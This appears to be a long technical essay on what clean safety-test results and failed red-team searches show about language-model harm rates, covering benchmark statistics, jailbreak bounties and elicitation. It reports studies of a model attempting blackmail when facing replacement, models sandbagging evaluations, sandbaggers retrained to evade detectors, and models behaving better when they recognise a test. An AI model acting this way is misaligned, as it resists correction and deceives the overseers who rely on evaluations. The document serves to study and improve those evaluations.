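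*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research of this kind on whether AI models scheme, which means secretly and strategically pursuing goals their developers do not want. It compares the field with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and people took this as evidence that she could combine words to name something new. She may have been naming the water and the bird separately. The paper argues that research on scheming similarly relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory of what scheming is, and describes models in terms that assume human-like intentions. In a contrived scenario, a model may also be continuing a story whose author has made the next step obvious.

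The natural reply is that an existence claim needs only one valid case. A single blackmail email in Anthropic's scenario refutes the claim that a model trained to be harmless will never write one unless a user tells it to, even though the company in the scenario is fictional. Engineers also test aircraft and bridges under contrived conditions to find failures before anyone gets hurt.

This reply answers the complaint about anecdotes only if the case is valid, and Summerfield and colleagues mostly doubt the interpretation. Washoe did make both signs, and if she was combining words, that one instance was enough to prove that an ape can. To test whether she was, an experimenter could have shown her a bird away from water to see whether she still signed "water", whereas filming a hundred more swans wouldn't have settled it. Similarly, anyone can check the claim "the model wrote an email threatening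 to reveal an affair" against the transcript. The claim "the model schemed to protect itself" is also about why the model wrote the email, so researchers need comparisons, such as the same scenario without the threat of a shutdown.

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. One might expect the opposite if the model had only been acting out an obvious fiction. But this is weak evidence about motive, because the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random and a model's statement about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

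The contrived setting also limits how far the claim generalizes. As with the phishing email written for a play, readers may see that a model can blackmail someone when it faces replacement and conclude that it generally does. The 96% figure makes this reading more likely, but it is the rate over repeated runs of one scenario, which Anthropic chose because it might produce harmful behaviour. To estimate how often blackmail would happen in real use, researchers would need to sample the situations in which people deploy the model.

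## What does a test run without failures show?

Evaluators who sample a model's behaviour often find no failures. This result supports a definite statement about the model's harm rate, provided the evaluator drew the test prompts at random from a fixed distribution, without regard to how the model answers them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a prompt drawn from the distribution has probability p of getting a harmful answer. The first answer is harmless with probability 1 − p, the first two are both harmless with probability (1 − p)^2, and all n are harmless with probability

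(1 − p)^n

If p is high, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore

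p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. This result does not rule out a lower rate, such as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the model would have a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of answering all 520 prompts harmlessly.

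The probability that the harm rate is below 0.57% depends partly on how plausible higher rates were before the test, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%.

The formula is not valid if the results influence the choice of prompts or the model. If a developer retrains a model until it passes all 520 prompts, the final run will show no failures, regardless of the harm rate on other prompts.

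### How strongly a clean run favours a lower rate

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. One hypothesis is that the harm rate is p, and the other is that it is only half of p. Kaur chose a half because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean run of n prompts has the likelihood ratio

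[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this ratio is 0.77. For someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test, the probability of the higher rate should fall only slightly, from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

For small p, the clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of about e^(np/2), where np is the number of failures the evaluator would expect at the higher rate. In 520 prompts, she would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and should be surprised to see none. At 0.1%, she would expect about half a failure, so seeing none is unsurprising.

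Kaur's two theorems come from solving this formula for n and for p. Suppose an evaluator wants a clean result to favour the lower rate by a factor F, and can afford at most N independent trials. The dividing line is a harm rate of about

(2 × ln F) / N

Under the first theorem, some feasible number of clean trials is enough above this rate. Under the second, no feasible number is enough below it, however varied the prompts are. With F = 2 and N = 100,000, the threshold is about 1 in 72,000. How large F should be depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly release a dangerous model.

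Kaur's table of sample sizes shows what this requires:

| What a clean run should achieve | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour half that rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at that rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Favour half that rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Favour half that rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

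Kaur calls the second theorem an impossibility result, but it depends on the assumed budget of 100,000 trials. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful prompts from each of five small models, or more than three million answers per model, and graded them all automatically. A larger budget lowers the harm rate that testing can establish, but a limit remains because each tenfold drop in that rate requires ten times as many trials.

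A harm rate depends on the scoring rule. A grader that flags borderline answers can raise the rate for a category of harm above the lowest rate the test can reliably detect, but a run without failures is then evidence about a broader kind of failure.

### One failure against 520 clean answers

Kaur also asks whether a clean run or a single failure is the stronger evidence. With the same pair of hypotheses, one failure in n trials has the likelihood ratio

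2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1)

The 2 is there because the higher rate makes any particular failure twice as likely, and the rest of the formula accounts for the n − 1 harmless answers. Converting Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into odds gives:

| Rates compared | 520 clean answers | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 14 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.8 to 1 for the lower |
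| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.95 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 to 1 for the lower | 1.99 to 1 for the higher |

The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.133%. Above that, Kaur concludes, the clean run is stronger evidence than even a reproduced failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because in the first two rows both results favour the lower rate. A single failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.267%. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.133% and 0.267%.

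The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of half of p as the rival rate. One failure can favour the higher rate by at most 2 to 1, because the rates differ by a factor of two. If the rival rate were a tenth of p, the limit would be 10 to 1. If the rival rate is zero, there is no limit, because a system that never fails cannot produce a failure. One valid failure therefore refutes the hypothesis that the rate is zero. By contrast, 520 clean answers favour a rate of zero over a rate of 0.1% by only 1.7 to 1.

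Kaur recognises this and treats separately the question of whether a model can produce an output at all. If a procedure reports a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced finding favours "can" over "cannot" by a factor of 1/ε, while a run without failures favours neither by much. The factor is 100 when ε is 1%, and better checking makes a reported failure stronger evidence by lowering ε.

### Eight test suites

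Kaur applied these formulas to eight published test suites. Here are the five whose sizes the paper states, with the chance that a model passes cleanly if its harm rate is 1% or 0.1%:

| Suite | Prompts | Clean run at 1% | Clean run at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% |
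| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to have less than a 5% chance of missing a 1% harm rate. None is large enough to do the same for a 0.1% rate.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts. Suppose an old model has a harm rate of 1% and a new one 0.5%. Kaur simulated how often each suite would detect the difference and got 14.9% for XSTest, 18.7% for HarmBench, 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for SafetyBench. An evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect it 80% of the time. So AdvBench can give fairly good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%, but it would usually fail to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

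This audit is less informative about the suites than it may appear, because the calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe and meant to catch models that refuse too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both points and justifies the common scale by noting that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment. The table is best read as showing what any test of a given size could establish if its prompts measured harm.

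### Prompts that pass or fail together

The formulas treat each prompt as an independent trial. But benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

In the extreme case, 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten versions each, and the model always treats all ten versions alike. The evaluator then has only 52 independent trials, and a run without failures gives an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.57%.

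Real prompts are usually less alike than this. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274. With groups of 25 it is 3.4, and they are worth about 153. Kaur warns that these are approximations and that an evaluator should not put an effective sample size into the exact formula for an upper bound. She should use a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

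Collecting several answers to each prompt also creates groups. Kaur's example is the model card, a published technical description, for Anthropic's Claude 2. Testers drew five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, though, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful answers, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per answer.

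The three million answers that Angell and colleagues collected from each model have the same limitation, because they cover only 313 prompts. They show precisely how the model responds to those prompts, but for a claim about all harmful prompts, the sample size is much closer to 313 than to three million.

### From test prompts to real users

By itself, a test run without failures bounds the harm rate only for the distribution that the prompts came from. For example, a model might fail on every request in Welsh but on none in English. If all the test prompts are in English, the test will find no failures, however many prompts it includes. In a service used only by Welsh speakers, every answer could still be harmful.

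To apply a test result to real use, an evaluator has to assume something about how the prompts in the two settings differ. For example, the evaluator might assume that no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. This assumption fails if users send any kind of prompt that the test leaves out. The calculation also assumes that the model answers a given prompt the same way in both settings, which a model that recognises tests might not do.

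Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to measure how much the benchmarks resemble ordinary use. On a standard measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. The benchmarks' designers wanted prompts that resemble those of attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check the resemblance.

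A test run without failures might not rule out failures even on queries that closely resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

In *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues make the distribution explicit and extend the method to conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals, they collected 100 related but milder questions and linked the ones with similar meanings. They then generated conversations in four ways:

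- picking questions at random, sometimes with a jailbreak added
- following links at random from one question to the next
- following links to a final question close to the harmful goal
- moving towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses

They sampled 50 conversations per goal for each method. GPT-4o judged whether any answer gave away the harmful information, and the researchers calculated a 95% interval for the probability of this. For conversations that ended close to the goal, the median intervals were:

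| Model | Chemical and biological goals | Cybercrime goals |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.5% to 24.3% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5% to 45.7% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% to 50.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 43.2% to 71.8% | 53.3% to 80.5% |

The researchers call these intervals certified bounds. The certificate covers conversations generated in exactly this way and judged by GPT-4o. An interval of 0.1% to 10.6% corresponds to one failure in 50 conversations. Even with no failures, the upper end would be 7.1%, so the test is too small to show that any model's rate is low. (The rule of three gives 6%, but a two-sided interval divides its 5% chance of error between both ends.)

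The high lower bounds are more useful. If a simple random procedure draws out harmful information in at least half of the conversations it generates, an attacker doesn't need much skill. This conclusion assumes only that attackers could use the same procedure and that GPT-4o judged correctly, so it holds even if the procedure doesn't resemble real use.

### Failures too rare to sample

Aviation engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before AI evaluators did. Regulators commonly expect a critical system in an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

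In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test software to confirm that its probability of failing during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

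Fixing each bug as it is found and projecting the improvement forward can still take far too much testing time. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it. The line reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

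Bugs become harder to find as testing continues because the ones that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply carry over the confidence they had before the fix. This matters for AI developers because they often respond to a red-team finding by training the model further, which may change its behaviour on many unrelated prompts.

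Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer who begins with no opinion about a system's reliability should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has passed a million test conversations has about an even chance of getting through the next million without failing, and a popular service may handle that many in a day.

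An observer who already had good reasons to trust the system before the test can expect more, but most of her confidence then comes from those reasons. In one example, engineers want a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but they will test it for only 1,000 hours. They essentially have to believe it will meet that target before they start testing. A good track record provides only limited support. If a company's last ten products all met the requirement, and an observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. That calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for AI models that differ greatly from their predecessors.

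Butler and Finelli's figures apply to systems that run continuously in real time. They calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. By the rule of three, bounding the harm rate at one in a billion requires three billion answers with no harmful ones among them. According to Angell and colleagues, people already send language models billions of queries a day, so such a test would be very expensive but not absurd.

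In a very long test run, the grader becomes the main source of doubt. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* that cheaper computing had made such runs feasible, which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct. If a grader catches a random half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers only doubles. But if it always misses one kind of harmful answer, even three billion clean results give no bound on how often that kind occurs.

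They also corrected readers who had credited them with claiming a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They had said only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

### Counting kinds of behaviour

The methods so far record only whether each test failed. A tester can also learn from the variety of the tests that passed. Software engineers do this in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits Böhme with observing that a fuzzer resembles an ecologist sampling species in a forest. In both cases, people see only some of what is there and want to know how much they have missed.

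In this analogy, a species might be a particular path through the program. The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the probability that the next input will reveal a new species:

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of inputs)

If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs without an error and has seen 20 species exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input belongs to a new species is 20 in a million. *STADS* (2018), which sets out the method, shows that this figure is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because such an input would belong to a species the fuzzer had not yet seen.

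In this example the rule of three gives a tighter bound, 3 in a million. But counting species also lets the tester estimate how many new ones she would find by running the fuzzer for longer, and so decide whether that is worthwhile. The bound is an estimate, not a guarantee, and it covers only errors that this fuzzer could reach.

Species are hard to define for a chatbot. If an evaluator sorted answers by topic, a harmless email about passwords and a phishing email might belong to the same species. The first harmful answer would then not count as a discovery, and the bound would fail. The evaluator would need categories fine enough to separate every harmful answer from all the harmless ones, and making that separation is most of the original problem.

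### Small probabilities for a single prompt

Unlike Butler and Finelli, an evaluator with access to a language model's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. She can therefore measure the probability of an answer that she would almost never see in a sample.

Angell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B each of the 313 StrongREJECT questions. When they took the most likely token at every step, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, their automatic grader called at least one answer harmful for 74.0% of the questions. Some of this may be grading error, because one wrongly flagged answer in 10,000 is enough for a question to be counted.

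Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the difference. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the unsafe version then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 samples, harmful answers appear about 250 times, which counts as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

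The method requires the unsafe version to be able to give every answer the original can. The researchers guarantee this mathematically, for instance by mixing some of the original model into the unsafe one. But a few hundred samples may not include a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, and the estimate will then probably be too low.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the harm rate for a single prompt, with no sampling error. They treat all possible answers to the prompt as a tree that branches at each token, and search the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Whenever they find a harmful beginning of an answer, they add its probability to a running total. Like the bug-finder's unrolled loop, this total is an under-approximation, so it can never exceed the true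 harm rate for that prompt, though a poor search can leave it too low to be very useful.

In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no failures and gave a 95% interval for the harm rate from 0 to 5.2%. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 4.25 × 10^−7, or about 1 in 2.4 million. This proof depends on the grader, which in this experiment counted any answer containing one of three listed terms as harmful.

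These figures leave a gap of five orders of magnitude between the lower and upper bounds. Searching for more harmful answers can narrow it only by raising the lower bound. Lowering the upper bound in the same way would mean adding up the probabilities of harmless answers until the total was nearly 1, which is infeasible for long answers because the probability is spread over too many of them.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

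The methods for single prompts don't cover prompts that evaluators never tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst of these will be. They start from the observation that prompts that all seem to fail as attacks can differ greatly in how close they come to succeeding.

For each test prompt they calculate p, the probability that it draws a particular harmful output. They convert it to a score,

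s = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and heat waves, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If s(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, s(n) grows in a straight line with log n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From 1,000 prompts, they can read off a forecast for the worst of 90,000.

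They checked the method on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate is the more dangerous mistake because it gives the developer false confidence.

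Most of these forecasts estimate the probability that a model will produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

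A forecast like this can warn a developer about failures that a clean test missed, but it isn't an upper bound. Ten points determine the line, so a few unusual prompts can tilt it, and nobody has checked whether it stays linear out to the billions of prompts that a popular service receives. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may break this assumption by adjusting their prompts to the model's answers.

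## What does a determined search that finds nothing show?

A skilled red-teamer reads each answer before she writes her next prompt, so her prompts aren't a random sample and the rule of three doesn't apply. If she sends 500 prompts and finds nothing, she can't conclude that the harm rate is below 0.6%. How much her search shows depends on how likely she was to find a problem if one existed.

### The value of a failed search

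Kaur describes a search with two probabilities: q1 is the chance that it succeeds on an unsafe model, and q0 is the chance that it succeeds on a safe one. A search can succeed on a safe model if the grader makes a mistake, or if "safe" means that the risk is acceptably low, not zero. The search fails with probability 1 − q1 on an unsafe model and 1 − q0 on a safe one, so a failure provides

|log2((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))|

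bits of evidence. One bit favours one hypothesis over the other by 2 to 1, two bits by 4 to 1, and three bits by 8 to 1.

Kaur works through two imaginary searches, which we can call sharp and blunt:

| Search | Succeeds on unsafe models | Succeeds on safe models | One failure favours "safe" by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 3.17 |
| Blunt | 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.58 |

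The sharp search fails on 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure is good evidence of safety, favouring "safe" by 9 to 1. An evaluator using a fixed benchmark to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to get evidence as strong. The blunt search succeeds against almost all models, safe or unsafe, and its occasional failures are weak evidence of safety. Even five independent failures favour "safe" by only 7.6 to 1, less than a single failure of the sharp search. Both searches succeed against 90% of unsafe models, so publishing only that rate would not distinguish them.

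If a search never succeeds on a safe model (q0 = 0), it is 1/(1 − q1) times as likely to fail on a safe model as on an unsafe one. That ratio is 10 if q1 is 90%, but only 2 if q1 is 50%.

### Why one campaign is one trial

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the answers to earlier ones, has run one trial. If her first idea about the model's weaknesses is wrong, most of the hundred prompts may fail for the same reason. According to Kaur, a real repetition starts over with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting the prompts as separate trials.

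Separate teams can also fail for the same reason. Suppose one unsafe model in ten has a kind of flaw that no red team knows how to look for, while every team finds the flaws in the other nine. Each team then has a q1 of 90%. Suppose also that no team raises false alarms. If five teams fail, someone who treats their failures as independent will multiply five ratios of 10 to 1 and get 100,000 to 1. The correct figure is still 10 to 1, because the teams all succeed or all fail on any one model.

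Evaluators can estimate q1 by running the search on positive controls, which are models they know have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate. If a search succeeds on nine controls out of ten, the 95% interval for q1 runs from about 56% to 99.7%. With q0 at 10%, a failed search could then multiply the odds that the model is safe by anywhere from 2 to more than 300. Estimating q0 is even harder, because it requires models that the evaluators know are safe.

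### Elicitation and password-locked models

Evaluators can change q1 a great deal by changing how they elicit a capability. Small prompt changes can matter. Earlier research found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Drawing more answers also helps, as Angell and colleagues found when they drew 10,000 per question.

Better tools can have a similar effect. In 2026 Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system called Anvil, in which copies of its model Claude look for ways past the safeguards on other models. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), says that Anvil got protected models to complete 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's previous system, which had fewer tools and a similar budget, managed 75. An evaluator with only the older system would have recorded dozens of failures that were due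 more to her tools than to the safeguards.

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples of the task. To find out when this works, they need models with abilities that are hidden but known to exist. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is there, then try to bring it out without the password.

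They also proposed a definition under which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. If the question is whether a model knows French words, telling it to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. Under this definition, a claim that a model lacks a capability covers every reasonable prompt, including ones that nobody has thought of.

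When the task required long answers, such as computer programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each one contains less information and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on one group of problems could also recover performance on others.

If many of the demonstrations were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, performance stayed lower no matter how many the researchers used. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) still recovered most of the ability, provided the demonstrations gave the model an adequate starting point. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write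 the demonstrations. This is a growing problem for evaluators, since the best models now do some things that no human expert can demonstrate.

### Models that score low although they can do better

A password-locked model is an artificial example of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in an evaluation. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, and clumsy attempts to remove dangerous knowledge could cause it by accident. A model might also do it to pursue a goal it acquired in training.

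Current models can deliberately underperform on tests when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models what score to aim for on a test of general knowledge. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform. The experiment doesn't show that any of them would underperform without being told to.

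Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether specialists could detect sandbagging models. A red team prepared five models for a blue team to classify. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

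The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it caught one sandbagger but missed the other and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than the average result of random guessing.

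Training did remove the sandbagging. After fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been holding back. In Kaur's terms, the procedure had a high q1 and a q0 well above zero. This ambiguity matters less when evaluating dangerous capabilities than when looking for sandbaggers. If one demonstration is enough to make a model perform a dangerous task, an attacker who can fine-tune the model can do the same, whatever the reason for its earlier low score.

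Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. They also tested only questions with clear right answers. Their ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often any method works.

A method that improved only sandbaggers would be much more useful for detecting them. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a candidate. The researchers added random noise to a password-locked model and tested it on questions about hazardous knowledge. The noise consistently raised the model's score in five repetitions, but did not detectably improve it when the questions included the password. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game ended and found it promising, but saw no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

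*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines another method, which psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 out of 100 right has probably recognised the correct answers and avoided them, because a guesser would do that badly less than once in a thousand tests. When told to underperform, the small language models in the study favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option A will score about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread, just as a model that knew nothing would. A score near 25% is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, even though a score far below that is good evidence that it is hiding some.

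Most tests of these detectors use a sandbagger that stays the same, but in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) retrained theirs to evade detection. They first trained small models to fail school mathematics problems whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating an audit. A detector that used only the text of the answers had an AUC of 0.978, which is the chance that it ranks a random answer from the audit above a random ordinary one. The researchers then twice retrained the model to remove the clues the detector was using. The AUC fell to 0.560, where 0.5 is guessing, although the marker still lowered the model's accuracy by at least 40 percentage points.

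Detectors that read a model's internal activity seemed to keep working after these changes. But one of them also flagged 99% of the examples from models that the researchers had fine-tuned harmlessly, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Versions trained to ignore harmless fine-tuning mostly failed on models from new training runs. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) similarly reports that such detectors vary from model to model and struggle to recognise new types of deception.

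One result appears to conflict with the earlier studies, in which fine-tuning worked. Soopal and colleagues trained a sandbagger on 50 correct solutions, and its accuracy during audits fell from 4% to 1%. Fine-tuning probably failed here because the 50 examples contained no audit marker, so they taught the model to do well in a situation where it already did well. Taylor and colleagues trained their models on the tests where the models underperformed, and found that training on other tests did not work. An evaluator who doesn't know what triggers the underperformance might therefore fine-tune a model carefully and still miss it.

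### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, also makes a failed search less informative. Suppose a search succeeds on 90% of positive controls and 10% of safe models, so that a failed search seems to favour safety by 9 to 1. If the model under test recognises the search and behaves better in response, the true probability of finding a failure that exists in that model (q1) might be only 50%, and a failed search would then favour safety by only 1.8 to 1. The evaluators can't see this in their results, because their controls didn't recognise the test.

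More tests may not help if a model's behaviour is determined by a single internal judgement about whether it is being tested. Every test then depends on that judgement, much as the five red teams shared a blind spot. Kaur uses information theory to argue that however many sources of evidence an evaluator combines, they can't reveal more about the model's safety than passes through the judgement they share. A search that finds a harmful output doesn't have this weakness, because the output is harmful even if the model recognised the test. Such outputs may then occur at a different rate in testing than in use, however.

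### Searching for ways past safeguards

Evaluators can use the same reasoning to judge a safeguard. Here, q1 is the chance that a search finds a way past the safeguard when one exists. Anthropic runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, on the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In one bounty, according to 智东西, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight questions. They found a serious jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three.

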